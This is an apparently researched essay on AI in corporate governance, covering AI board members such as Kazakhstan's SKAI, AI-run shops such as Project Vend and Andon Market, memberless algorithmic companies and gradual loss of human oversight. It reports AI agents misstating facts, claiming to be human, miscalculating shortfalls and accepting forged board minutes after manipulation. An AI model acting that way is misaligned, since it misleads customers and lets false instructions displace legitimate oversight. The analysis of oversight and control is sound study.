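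Lloyds's agent comes from Board Intelligence, a firm that sells software and advice to boards and also produced the most quoted survey on the subject. Board Intelligence (2026) surveyed more than 400 non-executive directors, chief executives and finance chiefs at companies with a turnover above £50 million in Britain, the United States, the Nordic countries and the Middle East. It found that 84% of their boards were debating which decisions people should lead and which AI should lead, and 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing the matter. Yet 40% thought boards would need little or only incremental change over the next five years.

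Board Intelligence sells board software, so it benefits when boards believe that their rivals are already rethinking decisions. Jørgensen, who cites the 49% figure, also works for the firm. "Debating" could mean anything from a standing committee to a single informal remark. The figures are therefore decent evidence that the subject comes up, but they do little to show that boards have handed anything over to AI. The firm's chief executive, Pippa Begg, told Birchall that an AI might one day interrupt a meeting to disagree, but that giving it a legal vote would be "a dangerous leap".

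Other surveys suggest that directors began using AI before their companies set rules for it. OnBoard (2026), another seller of board software, surveyed 531 governance professionals and found that 92% of the directors among them used AI for board work, while 63% of boards had no formal policy on it. The accounting firm Deloitte found that boards mainly use AI to review reports, summarise material and prepare questions, and that most respondents had no AI policy written for the board. Some directors are presumably putting confidential papers into the chatbots they use at home. This risks leaks, and directors may also arrive at the meeting with different summaries of the same papers, without knowing what the others' summaries left out.

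### Relying on software under Delaware law

Directors can't check everything, so the law lets them rely on others. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also covers reports from outside experts, provided the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the matter is within the expert's competence. If an investment bank values a rival company at £200 million and is badly wrong, directors who reasonably relied on the bank are still protected.

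An AI valuation fits these conditions badly. The statute protects reliance on people, and software is not a person who can exercise professional judgment or accept responsibility for it, as an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, points out. Competence is also harder to establish. A valuer has qualifications and a history of similar work, whereas a model may be excellent at reading accounts and poor at judging whether customers will stay, yet write equally fluently about both. The supplier may also replace the model with a different version a month after the company tests it.

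According to the Mondaq article, a board should rely on the people who use and check the AI, not on the AI's output. In the article's example, the finance director would run the valuation, test its assumptions and present the result as her own. The directors would rely on her, and she would answer for the result. This works if she does test the valuation. If she signs an analysis she had no time to examine, the board is relying on nominal approval and may not be able to tell.

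The rule also creates a problem for boards that want to depend less on management. A director gets the clearest protection when she relies on an AI analysis that comes through the managers, and the weakest when she relies on one she obtained separately to check them. She can reduce the problem by using her own tool only to find questions. If it shows that earlier acquisitions missed their targets, she can ask the finance director to explain, and the answer then comes from someone she is allowed to rely on. A board could also hire an outside expert to run the analysis and take responsibility for it, though that would cancel much of the software's expected savings.

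### From VITAL to Aiden Insight

The first widely reported AI board member predates language models. In May 2014, Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, appointed an algorithm called VITAL (Validating Investment Tool for Advancing Life Sciences), according to Fergana, a news agency covering Central Asia. VITAL analysed data on biotechnology companies to help the firm decide which to back. The firm advertised that VITAL had a vote, but it was never legally a director. The human board members in effect agreed not to make an investment unless VITAL recommended it. This gave the algorithm a veto, which is more power than one vote among several, although the human members could end the agreement whenever they liked.

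In 2024 International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, added an AI observer to its board without giving it a vote. The system, Aiden Insight, comes from the Abu Dhabi technology company G42. It follows board discussions and offers analysis and recommendations while directors are still talking. *The rise of AI board members*, from the International Bar Association, lists risk assessment and the monitoring of ethics and compliance among the system's tasks. An adviser that speaks during the meeting can affect a decision more than one that only prepares papers, because directors have less time to check what it says.

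### SKAI at Samruk-Kazyna

Kazakhstan went further on 26 September 2025, when its government elected an AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the country's sovereign wealth fund. SKAI filled a seat that a presidential aide had just left. The fund holds the state's stakes in many of the country's largest companies, including its railway and its uranium producer. The government is the fund's only shareholder, and the prime minister chairs its board.

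The fund presented SKAI to the public a few days later. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) called it a "digital independent member" with voting rights and said it uses a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and draws on laws, internal rules and the board's decisions since 2008. It runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's portfolio, so its data stay in the country. Marabai (2025) writes in *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that SKAI could vote on strategic and financial matters. Computer specialists whom Fergana consulted called the appointment a publicity stunt, though one thought a system with well-organised data could be useful.

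Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) describes SKAI's contribution to its first meeting, on 17 October. SKAI reported that the fund had bought 721 billion tenge's worth of goods from domestic producers in the first nine months of 2025, up 75% from 411 billion in the same period of 2024. It also forecast that the year's total would comfortably exceed the plan, partly because of an order for locomotives. An employee could have put the same facts on a slide, and management was happy for the board to hear them.

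By January 2026, SKAI had taken part in six board meetings, each with three to seven items. It produced an opinion on each item and voted accordingly. Ablaikhan Ospanov, Samruk-Kazyna's managing director for digitalisation, said that SKAI and the other directors had voted for practically everything, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"*.

A record of almost always voting yes is hard to interpret. Managers and committees work on proposals before they reach a board, so most deserve approval, and a careful human director would also vote yes nearly every time. But a system that approved everything without reading it would have produced almost the same record. SKAI's opinions would be more informative than its votes, especially any that pointed out a weakness and led managers to change a proposal before the meeting. Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* gives the number of meetings in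 its account of SKAI's work, but no such example.

The financial regulator found that only a natural person may be a director. It also told the minority shareholders' association that the fund's corporate governance code had no provisions on AI, according to TASS. The fund defended the appointment by telling the association that, under its own special law, the sole shareholder elects the board's members and had elected SKAI. *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025), by the Central Asian law firm Unicase, argues that this defence is unconvincing because the special law specifies who elects directors but sets no separate rule on who is eligible, so the general rule still applies. On the fund's reading, the government could also elect a company as a director, which Kazakhstan's ordinary company law doesn't allow.

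Unicase worried more about the validity of the board's decisions, which include issuing bonds and buying large stakes in other companies. Directors in Kazakhstan may not delegate their functions, yet somebody has to upload SKAI's documents and arrange its part in the meeting. The problem is worst in absentee voting, where members send in ballots without meeting. This raises the questions of whether an employee signs for SKAI and whether its ballot counts towards the quorum. Of the board's 21 meetings in 2025, 16 were absentee votes, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, which also reports that SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings after its election.

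The law firm Unicase advised investors to seek written assurances of compensation in case a court annulled a decision. But a challenge seems unlikely. Under the provision Unicase discusses, only a shareholder, or a director who was absent or voted against the decision, can bring one. The only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI, and the directors rarely vote against decisions.

The fund has since described the appointment more modestly. A draft document for the state railway's planned share listing in Hong Kong, *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, calls SKAI an additional board member "on a pilot basis". Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists it as an ordinary member, but not as one of the four independent directors. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* describes it as a platform "used in the work of the Board". But in May 2026 the stock exchange, KASE,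 announced that the board had "eight people", a total that includes SKAI (*Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed*, 2026).

Dropping the word "independent" was sensible, because SKAI depends on the government that owns the fund and on a company that the board should supervise, even if nobody ever tells it how to vote. A ministry owns the language model and a portfolio company owns the computer, while the government elects the board and supplies its chairman. SKAI also relies on a library of past decisions. This should help it detect when a proposal departs from precedent, but a bad practice that the board has approved since 2008 will look normal.

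On 1 December 2026 the fund got a new chief executive, Zhenis Kassymbek, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev called for a thorough reform. Tokayev complained of bureaucracy, corruption and ineffective boards of directors (Kemelova, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*). He said that 57% of the fund's purchases without competition were between companies in its own group, and that the fund wrote the procurement rules, made the purchases and checked its own compliance. His criticism wasn't aimed at SKAI, which had held its seat for only 14 months. But at its first meeting SKAI had reported how much the fund was buying from domestic firms. The share bought without competition would have been a more useful figure, since the government had appointed SKAI to make the fund more transparent.

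### What one vote is worth

SKAI's vote attracted most of the attention, but a single vote on a board that nearly always agrees has very little effect. Suppose a board has eight human directors and one AI, and each human votes yes with probability 0.95, independently of the others. If everyone votes and a simple majority decides, the AI's vote matters only when the humans split four to four. The probability of that is

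70 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.00036,

where 70 is the number of ways to choose which four of the eight vote yes. The AI would decide about 0.036% of votes, or one in 2,800. Samruk-Kazyna's board considered 79 items in 2025, and at that rate a tie would come up about once in 35 years.

The board that SKAI actually joined had six human members, according to Asia-Plus' *Kazakhstan introduces AI network as member of Samruk-Kazyna Board of Directors*. A three-to-three split is more likely, at about 0.21%, but would still happen only about once in six years. If the prime minister had a casting vote as chairman, he could settle some of those ties.

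The least realistic assumption in this calculation is that directors vote independently. Directors read the same papers, hear the same arguments and often watch one another vote. If they tend to follow the chair, ties almost never happen. A director may be especially reluctant to oppose a chair who is also the prime minister. Managers also withdraw proposals that look likely to fail.

Shared doubts can have the opposite effect. Suppose that two items in every hundred are divisive, so that each of the eight directors is as likely to vote no as yes, and that each director votes yes about 96% of the time on the rest. The average yes vote is still 95%, but the board now splits evenly on 27% of the divisive items, which raises the overall rate of ties to about 0.56%, some sixteen times the first figure. The AI would then cast a deciding vote about once every two years, nearly always on one of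 the divisive items.

The AI's advice could matter far more often than its vote. Suppose the eight directors read the AI's opinion before they vote, and an unfavourable one lowers each director's probability of voting yes from 95% to 60%. Even if they still vote independently, the proposal now fails to get five of their eight votes about 41% of the time, compared with 0.04% before. The AI could have as large an effect by recommending that a proposal wait for another meeting, or by leaving a risk out of its summary.

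An AI observer such as Aiden Insight can have more influence than a voting member whom the other directors ignore, so barring AI from voting leaves most of that influence in place. Boards could control it better by keeping the AI's opinions with the minutes, recording when directors followed them, and having someone check a sample against what later happened. Samruk-Kazyna plans to extend its AI assistants to the companies it owns, and wants AI to support up to 70% of decisions within two years. Unless the companies record how the AI supported each decision, nobody will be able to tell how many decisions it effectively made.

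### Li's artificial fiduciaries

Zhaoyi Li has made the fullest case for AI directors, which she would allow to fill a minority of a board's independent seats. In *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024), she gives them a status between that of a human fiduciary and a tool. Her argument starts from the failings of human independent directors, who vary widely in quality and may owe their seats to the chief executive, hope for invitations to other boards or lack the time for the work. An AI system is not influenced by the prospect of other board seats and can read all of the board's papers.

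As Heminway summarises it, companies would train these systems on past board decisions. The law would limit their terms, set rules for renewing their contracts and define the extent of their voting rights. Li also suggests what care and loyalty could mean for software. For care, she looks to the quality of the training data, the diligence and diversity of the people who choose it, and the procedures for selecting and evaluating the system. The system's output would have to meet the usual standard of conduct. For loyalty, she wants impartial programmers, a wide range of data sources and protection for the company's secrets.

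Most of these are duties of the people who build and buy the system, which makes liability the weakest point of the proposal. Li would let shareholders sue an AI director, but an AI has no property, so a judgment against it would pay them nothing and the prospect of one wouldn't deter it. The company, the supplier or an insurer would have to pay instead, and if the company paid, the shareholders would be compensating themselves. Li builds on a 2014 proposal by Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson to let companies hire a professional firm to provide their board services. Such a firm has assets and a reputation to lose. If it used AI to do the work and was liable for the results, shareholders could recover damages from it, and the AI would not need to be a director.

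Loyalty is a different problem, because an AI without a career can still serve its supplier's interests. Suppose the supplier also provides the company's accounting software, and the board must decide whether to replace it. A human director with ties to the supplier would have to declare them and abstain. Nobody could tell from a model's answers whether its training had made it slightly too favourable to the supplier's products, and the supplier might not know either. The same supplier might also provide AI directors to two competitors bidding for the same factory. Even if the two copies of the model shared no confidential information, each could predict fairly well how the other would reason.

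Li answers several other objections, including hidden bias, reasoning that nobody can inspect and the loss of human moral judgment, mainly by pointing to technologies and practices that would reduce these problems. She also considers whether human directors would give the AI's view too much weight. Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors for the search firm Odgers, similarly told Birchall that AI could become a new source of groupthink if directors rely on a tool that few of them understand.

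The danger is greater across companies than within one. When a thousand boards consider whether to borrow heavily while interest rates are low, their human directors will make different mistakes. But if the boards all consult the same two or three models, and those models underestimate the chance that rates will rise, many companies will be overexposed at once. A board can protect itself by consulting a second model or by asking directors to write down their views before they see the AI's, but neither precaution does much about an error that all the leading models share.

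Heminway would not recommend an AI director, but she asks how different Li's artificial fiduciaries are from what directors already do when they consult public AI tools that nobody has adapted to board work. The difference in liability is large, because directors who consult such tools are still responsible for the decision. The difference in how boards reach decisions may be small, and Li's artificial fiduciaries would at least come with selection procedures and evaluations that a chatbot on a director's phone lacks.

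### Simulated board meetings

Researchers at the business school INSEAD have tested a more radical arrangement, in which AI agents fill every board seat. They simulated board meetings at a fictional company, using a type of exercise designed to train directors. Human participants played the roles in some meetings and language-model agents played them in others, all working from the same case. The researchers compared how well the boards discussed the problem and reached a decision, and the AI boards did better overall.

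This is believable, because language models are good at what scores well in such comparisons. They read all the papers, keep to the agenda, respond to one another's points and end with a clear list of actions. Human boards often let one confident person talk for too long. A human chair could learn from the AI meetings even if no AI ever joins a real board.

However, a simulation leaves out much of what makes directing a company hard. The writer of a training case puts the relevant facts in the papers, whereas the directors of the kitchen company have to suspect that a customer is leaving when no paper mentions it. They may find out by visiting a factory or noticing that the sales manager avoids a question. Nobody can observe how a fictional company fares after the meeting, so nobody learns whether a decision that looked well reasoned was wrong. The participants also have no money or reputation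 at stake and no long-standing quarrels. Fear of liability can make real directors timid, but it also gives them a reason to refuse a deal that everyone else wants.

The simulation also did not test the arrangement companies are most likely to try, in which one AI works with several people who know they will be held responsible for the result. A good test would give an AI adviser to some real boards, chosen at random, and compare their acquisitions with those of the other boards some years later. Few companies would volunteer, and chance affects acquisitions so much that the researchers would need a large sample.

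### Shareholders who vote with AI

AI also affects boards through the shareholders who elect them. A large investment manager may own shares in thousands of companies, each with an annual meeting where shareholders elect directors and vote on executive pay and shareholder proposals. If 3,000 companies each put ten items to a vote, the manager has 30,000 votes to cast, most of them within a few months in spring. At five minutes each, they would take 2,500 hours.

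Most managers have therefore bought help from proxy advisers, firms that analyse the items and recommend how to vote. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have over 90% of the American market. Company executives have long complained that the two have too much power and sometimes get facts wrong. Republican politicians object to their support for some environmental and social proposals. Glass Lewis announced in 2025 that it would stop issuing a standard set of recommendations by 2027 and help clients apply their own policies instead.

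In January 2026 the asset management arm of JPMorgan Chase, which looks after more than $7 trillion, said it would stop using proxy advisers for votes at American companies. It replaced them with Proxy IQ, an internal AI platform that analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to the bank's portfolio managers. The managers still formally decide, but they have the same 30,000 votes to cast in the same few months, and those who used to follow the proxy adviser ISS on routine items will probably now follow Proxy IQ.

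This change makes shareholder votes less predictable for boards. A board that wanted to give its chief executive an unusual bonus could read ISS's published policy, estimate whether the firm would object, and telephone it to correct a mistake. If twenty large investors each have their own system with unpublished criteria, the board has to guess how each system will judge the bonus. Companies will probably respond by writing their reports for these systems. They might repeat phrases that seem to earn approval, as job applicants do when they know that software will read their CVs, and human shareholders would then learn less from the reports.

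Using separate systems also has advantages. An error at ISS could affect votes at many investors at once, whereas twenty systems can make separate mistakes. An investor can also build its own priorities into its system and look closely at small companies that used to get a standard answer. But if most of the systems use the same few language models, investors may end up agreeing with one another as much as they did when they all followed ISS.

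Boards may be using those models as well. Suppose an AI adviser tells the kitchen company's directors that a forecast of 8% growth is reasonable, and they buy the rival. The following spring, investors use AI to assess whether the directors deserve re-election. If it runs on the same model, it may make the same mistake about the forecast. Shareholders are supposed to catch a board's mistakes when they vote, but they would then miss this one unless an analyst had called the rival's customers.

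## Companies managed by AI

On the boards described so far, people ran the company and an AI such as SKAI at most advised or voted. A board of people could also supervise a company run by software. For example, the directors of the kitchen-equipment maker could replace their chief executive with an AI agent that orders steel, sets prices, hires staff and decides which products to drop.

A board controls a human chief executive largely through her concern for her bonus, her reputation and her next job. An AI agent has no such concerns, so the directors lose most of their usual means of control. However, they can test the agent on hundreds of simulated crises before they appoint it, record everything it does and rewrite its instructions overnight. The record is of limited use because it is too long for the directors to read in full. An agent that makes 2,000 decisions a day will have made about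 60,000 by the next monthly meeting, so they can only read a sample or have another AI read all of it.

### Self-driving subsidiaries

In *Self-Driving Corporations?*, the Oxford law professors Armour and Eidenmüller (2020) expected the first companies managed by AI to be "self-driving subsidiaries", which belong to a larger company and do one narrow job without human managers. AI systems at the time could handle single functions but not run a whole company. Large corporate groups already put limited functions into separate subsidiaries, such as a company that only holds a pool of loans and passes the repayments to investors. Another candidate is a company set up for a single driverless taxi, with software driving the car, taking orders and sending bills.

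Some places already allow AI to manage companies. The Cayman Islands do not require any director to be human. Delaware requires directors to be human, but a company's charter can take the power to manage away from the board, and on one reading of the law a company could have no board at all.

The owner of a taxi fleet would save on wages and also limit its losses. Suppose each taxi belongs to its own company, whose only asset is a $50,000 car. Each year the taxi has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $2 million of harm. The expected harm is $20,000 a year, but the company can lose no more than the car, so its expected loss is $500. Better brakes would halve the risk and cost $3,000 a year. They would prevent $10,000 of expected harm but save the owner only $250, so the owner has no financial reason to buy them.

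Companies run by people have the same problem, but the law can also hold their managers liable. Armour and Eidenmüller would make a self-driving company pay for any harm its software unlawfully causes, even if nobody was careless, and would bar it from registering without proof of insurance. An insurer covering the full $2 million would charge about $20,000 a year without the brakes and $10,000 with them, plus its own costs, so the owner would buy the brakes. Lawmakers could instead make shareholders pay in proportion to their shares, but that is harder to enforce because owners can hide behind chains of foreign companies.

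### From managers to goals

Much of company law exists because managers may put their own interests first. Armour and Eidenmüller argue that software has no interests of its own and pursues the goal it is given "precisely and thoroughly", so the law should focus more on the goal. Human managers can work with a vague goal. German law, for example, requires them to act in the best interests of the company and leaves them to decide what that means. Software that maximises a number needs a goal that specifies how much the share price counts, over how many years, and what to do when two aims conflict. If software managed a company that ran a nuclear power plant, and its goal was to raise the share price in the short term, it could do great damage by following its instructions perfectly.

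Armour and Eidenmüller propose that the law define a range of permitted goals for software that runs a company. The founders would declare at registration that the software stayed within that range, and the authorities would wind up any company that left it. Officials would not decide case by case which companies were socially acceptable, because the resulting uncertainty would discourage risky but useful investments.

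The proposal, like Coglianese and Lehr's case for lawful algorithms, fits language models less well. An official could approve the instruction "make a profit within the law" and still know very little about what the company would do. Armour and Eidenmüller also place liability on the company rather than its software supplier, because the company designs and deploys the system and can prevent failures most cheaply. This reasoning is less obvious when a company rents a general model whose training it cannot see or change.

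### A simulated car company

In an early test between February and July 2024, 344 people and OpenAI's language model GPT-4o each ran a simulated car company in a game. The people included college students and senior executives at a South Asian bank, according to Entrepreneur. Players had to raise their company's market value for as long as possible without a virtual board dismissing them.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) reports that GPT-4o beat human players on profit and market share in a game but coped badly with unpredictable shocks. Hamza Mudassir, one of the researchers, said it did not do well at surviving in the job, which was half the aim of the game. His firm had designed the game, so an independent repeat would be useful. A game also carries out every order exactly as given and always supplies correct figures, which a real company may not. GPT-4o is now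 far behind the leading models, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, gave an AI model a real business to run. Project Vend began with a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment in Anthropic's San Francisco office. An agent nicknamed Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves.

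The shop lost money. Anthropic reported that Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they cost and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It also gave Anthropic's staff a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius said it would end discount codes but offered them again within days. At one point it claimed to be a person who would deliver goods in a blue blazer.

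For the second phase, the companies used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. They also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), but Anthropic doubts that Cash caused the improvement. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which, unlike discounts, gave up the whole price. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Cash was also careless with figures. With sales of $2,649.20 against a $15,000 target, one of its messages gave the shortfall as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

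Both agents ran on the same underlying model, which Anthropic thinks is why they shared so many weaknesses. Requiring Claudius to look up both the price and the delivery date before quoting either helped more than the AI chief executive did. A board that uses one AI to supervise another gains little if both make the same mistakes.

People still did a lot of the work. They delivered the goods, and Claudius had to ask a person before every purchase. An employee stopped the two agents from agreeing to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, a kind of contract that American law has banned since 1958. Another pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire a security guard, and that its offer of $10 an hour was below California's minimum wage.

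Anthropic's employees teased the system, but they also worked with it. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who ran a version of the shop in their newsroom, talked it into giving away its entire stock, as Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls. According to the newspaper, one reporter produced forged board minutes suspending the AI chief executive's authority, and the agents accepted them. An AI manager needs a reliable way to distinguish real board instructions from fake ones.

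### A shop and a café

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses. It leased a San Francisco shop for three years at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The founders say they want to measure what AI can manage, not build a chain of shops, but Luna's instruction was to make a profit. Luna named the shop Andon Market, chose its stock, prices and opening hours, and hired two full-time workers.

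After about five months, Luna had just over $60,000 left. It had taken in about $20,000, and the AI had cost about as much, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Those figures probably understate the loss. If the revenue went back into the budget, Luna had spent about $60,000. After $37,500 for rent and $20,000 for the AI, that leaves $2,500 for stock, decoration and two people's wages, so Andon Labs must be paying some of the costs separately. Bloomberg reported that in April Luna had calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. Its actual revenue was roughly $130 a day.

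Some of the reasons are ordinary shopkeeping errors. Luna ordered too many scented candles and priced a book that normally sells for $25 at $48. A reporter who visited in September had to buy a soda from Luna by telephone, although a human clerk was standing at the counter. The clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist, according to Slashdot. He said he sometimes ignored instructions to check something in the back, to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. He also called Luna a decent manager because it was flexible about time off.

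Luna's best-known decision was a dismissal in August 2026. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Reports differ on how lenient Luna had been. Stan mentions months of warnings and extra training, while etailment counts 27 late arrivals without a warning.

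Andon Labs legally employs all the staff and guarantees their pay, so Luna's mistakes cannot cost them their wages. According to etailment, the company also had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law. Co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the company's café in Stockholm has no human "decision-makers". The AI there advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by telephone and made job offers. But in the shop, at least, people made or prompted some of the most important decisions about staff.

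The café's agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. It then bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches (Willison, 2026). A human manager who had seen the kitchen would not have bought the eggs. The errors have changed since Claudius invented a payment account, but many still come from poor knowledge of the physical place the agent is managing.

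Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August, when Anthropic already had stronger models, so a newer agent might do better. Other founders are trying narrower tasks. HeadTopics' *AI Agents Build Biotech Labs as Start-Ups Shrink to Single Operators* describes an agent with a budget of about $500,000 that buys instruments for an automated laboratory and tells human contractors how to install them. Its owners had built two such laboratories and put what they had learned into the agent's instructions. This is close to the limited, well-understood job that Armour and Eidenmüller expected to come first. However, the account relies on the founders' word, and the laboratory was still under construction. Andon Labs has opened a waiting list for Pion, an agent meant to run any company, though the results from its own shop are not encouraging.

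### A company without members

Each of these businesses has an owner who can shut it down. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has described a way to remove the owner. It uses the limited liability company (LLC), an American type of company whose owners, called members, write most of its rules in an operating agreement.

A founder sets up an LLC with herself as the only member. In the operating agreement, she commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides, and she transfers the program and some money to the company. Then she resigns. If the company survives her resignation, it can still own property, sign contracts and sue, and the agreement still binds it to follow the program. State laws that deny AI personhood might not prevent this arrangement, because the program controls the company without being a legal person itself. Bayern, Burri and colleagues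 later applied the idea to other legal systems, and complained that debates about regulating autonomous systems had neglected company law.

The founder's resignation is the weak step, because many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern treats this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override, since the model statute copied by several states does not list it among the rules members cannot change. Another legal scholar, Matthew Scherer, doubts that courts would accept the arrangement. Legislatures presumably allowed the 90 days so that heirs or creditors could find a new member, and a judge may not believe they meant to let a company run forever without one. The founder could instead have two LLCs own each other, so that neither lacks a member, but a judge who rejected the first arrangement would have little reason to accept the second. No court appears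 to have ruled on either.

Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), assumed that the construction would work and called such companies a threat to humanity, a claim Armour and Eidenmüller regard as hyperbole. He expected them to do best in crime, because the police would have nobody to arrest. He also warned that a single government could do little about them, because a company can register wherever the law is most permissive and move if the law tightens. States and small countries compete for registrations, so one of them will probably offer lax rules. Governments also often don't know who controls the companies they register, so they could not easily tell which ones had no human controller.

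Armour and Eidenmüller also worry about permissive jurisdictions, at least in the short run. Some countries apply the law of the place where a company is really managed, but software can be managed from anywhere, so a company's owners would choose the law by choosing where to register. They thought Delaware would be unwise to compete with permissive jurisdictions. The state has a draft bill on companies managed by AI agents, and the insurance and human supervision required in the final text will largely show whether legislators agree.

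A company without members would still depend on people. Banks generally have to identify who controls a client before they open an account, and the supplier of a rented AI model can cut off the company's access. A criminal could get round both obstacles by using a front man and running a freely available model on his own computers. But criminals already hide behind ordinary shell companies, which, unlike a company without members, have owners who can take the money out.

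### What the directors would still have to decide

A more common problem arises in companies with owners, where the people who set up the software may do so for their own benefit. *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* (Enriques and Zetzsche, 2019) responds to predictions that technology will make boards unnecessary. The fallacy is to compare real boards, faults included, with an ideal technology. Software does not remove conflicts of interest, because somebody selects and configures it.

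Suppose the largest shareholder of the kitchen-equipment maker also owns a steel mill. She persuades the company to configure its AI manager to give great weight to reliable delivery, which favours her mill because it is nearby. The AI manager then buys her steel at 8% above the market price and gives sensible reasons for each order. If the company buys steel worth £10 million a year at market prices, she gains £800,000 a year at the other shareholders' expense. A human buyer under pressure might have done the same, but might also have complained to a director. The AI manager would have no reason to complain unless someone had told it who owned the mill.

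Armour and Eidenmüller agree that discretion moves to the people who design and test the systems, as it did in automated government agencies, but they still expect conflicts between managers and owners to matter less in the long run. Enriques and Zetzsche's view is more convincing, because a biased setting can affect every purchase the company makes and is harder to notice than a dishonest manager.

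The directors would therefore have to choose the system, or at least make sure that nobody with a stake in its decisions had chosen it alone. They would also have to decide what the company is for, and they could do so without realising it. Petersson is pleased that Luna treats its staff kindly, but he says more ruthless models made more money in tests. A board that picked its AI manager by comparing simulated profits might choose a harsher employer without discussing how to treat employees.

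Directors also have to decide what the agent can do without approval. They could let it order stock freely but leave dismissals and long contracts to people, as Andon Labs in effect does with dismissals. If a person must approve every purchase, as with Claudius, the company saves less, and the person soon starts approving purchases without checking them. If nobody has to approve purchases, the directors need to know how much money the agent could lose before anyone noticed. They would also have to pay a few people who understood the business well enough to take over, even though this would look wasteful while the software was working.

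Finally, someone has to decide when to stop running a business at a loss. Andon Labs can keep its unprofitable shop open because it also runs the shop to learn about AI. The directors of an ordinary retailer with Luna's results would have to choose between a new model, a different location and closing, and the lease would still have more than two years to run.

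## How authority could pass from people to AI

People who hand a company, ministry or town council over to AI can take back control only while somebody still knows how to run it. An institution could lose the ability to take back control in four ways: it may come to depend on an AI assistant, follow rivals that have already handed over decisions, appoint an AI by law, or be taken over by a small group using AI. These paths differ in how visible they are and how long people have to change their minds, and one can lead to another.

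### Assistance that becomes dependence

Suppose an agency that pays heating grants has a long backlog and buys an AI system that recommends a decision in each case. At first, caseworkers read every file before a decision letter goes out. They agree with nearly all the recommendations, so after a year the agency lets the system send the letters and has staff check a sample. It then stops replacing caseworkers who retire. Five years later, the rules have changed several times, the only complete version of them is in the software, and none of the remaining staff has ever decided a case alone. Each step saved money, and nobody ever decided that the AI should be in charge.

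*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls part of this process "anticipatory disinvestment". Firms and workers stop investing in a skill once they expect machines to take it over, which may be years before machines can. If young people don't train as caseworkers because they expect the job to disappear, agencies will have fewer people to hire and will rely more on software.

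A drop in the number of recommendations that staff reject can be an early sign of dependence, but it can also mean the software has improved. The agency would learn more by switching the system off for a day and counting how many cases its staff could decide correctly. It can return decisions to staff fairly easily while it still employs enough experienced caseworkers to train others. Once they have left, rebuilding the office would take years, and people would be waiting for their grants in the meantime.

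In 2025 and 2026 most institutions were near the start of this process. In Congress, for example, people still reviewed most of what AI wrote. The Congressional Research Service rejected nearly all the AI summaries it tested, which it could do only because it still employed people who write such summaries.

### Forty checks a day

Suppose the heating-grant system issues 4,000 decisions a day and 1% of them, or 40, are wrong. One official can check 40 files a day if each takes her ten minutes. If she picks them at random, she checks 1% of the decisions and finds, on average, 0.4 errors a day, even if she catches every error in the files she checks. On about two days in three she finds none. The agency would need 100 officials to check every file, and it bought the system to avoid paying them.

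The official's work is still useful for measuring the system's error rate. Over 250 working days she reads 10,000 files and finds about 100 errors, enough to estimate the rate at roughly 0.8% to 1.2%. If the rate doubled, she would probably notice within about a month. But about 9,900 of the year's 10,000 wrong decisions stand unless somebody complains. If the agency tells applicants that a human oversees each decision, it is offering them nominal approval, however diligent she is.

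With targeted review, she checks the files most likely to be wrong. The agency might flag files where two records conflict, the income data are old or the sum is unusually large. Suppose it flags 400 of the 4,000 files, and these contain 28 of the 40 errors. Then about one in 14 flagged files is wrong, and if she checks 40 of them she finds 2.8 errors on average, seven times as many as before.

Flags only catch the kinds of error that somebody expected. The widow whose son is still registered at her house has clean, recent records, so her file isn't flagged. The agency therefore also needs some random checks. With 30 targeted and ten random checks a day, the official would find about 2.2 errors and might also come across the widow's file. Appeals are another kind of targeted review, because applicants know their own circumstances, but people the agency has overpaid rarely appeal.

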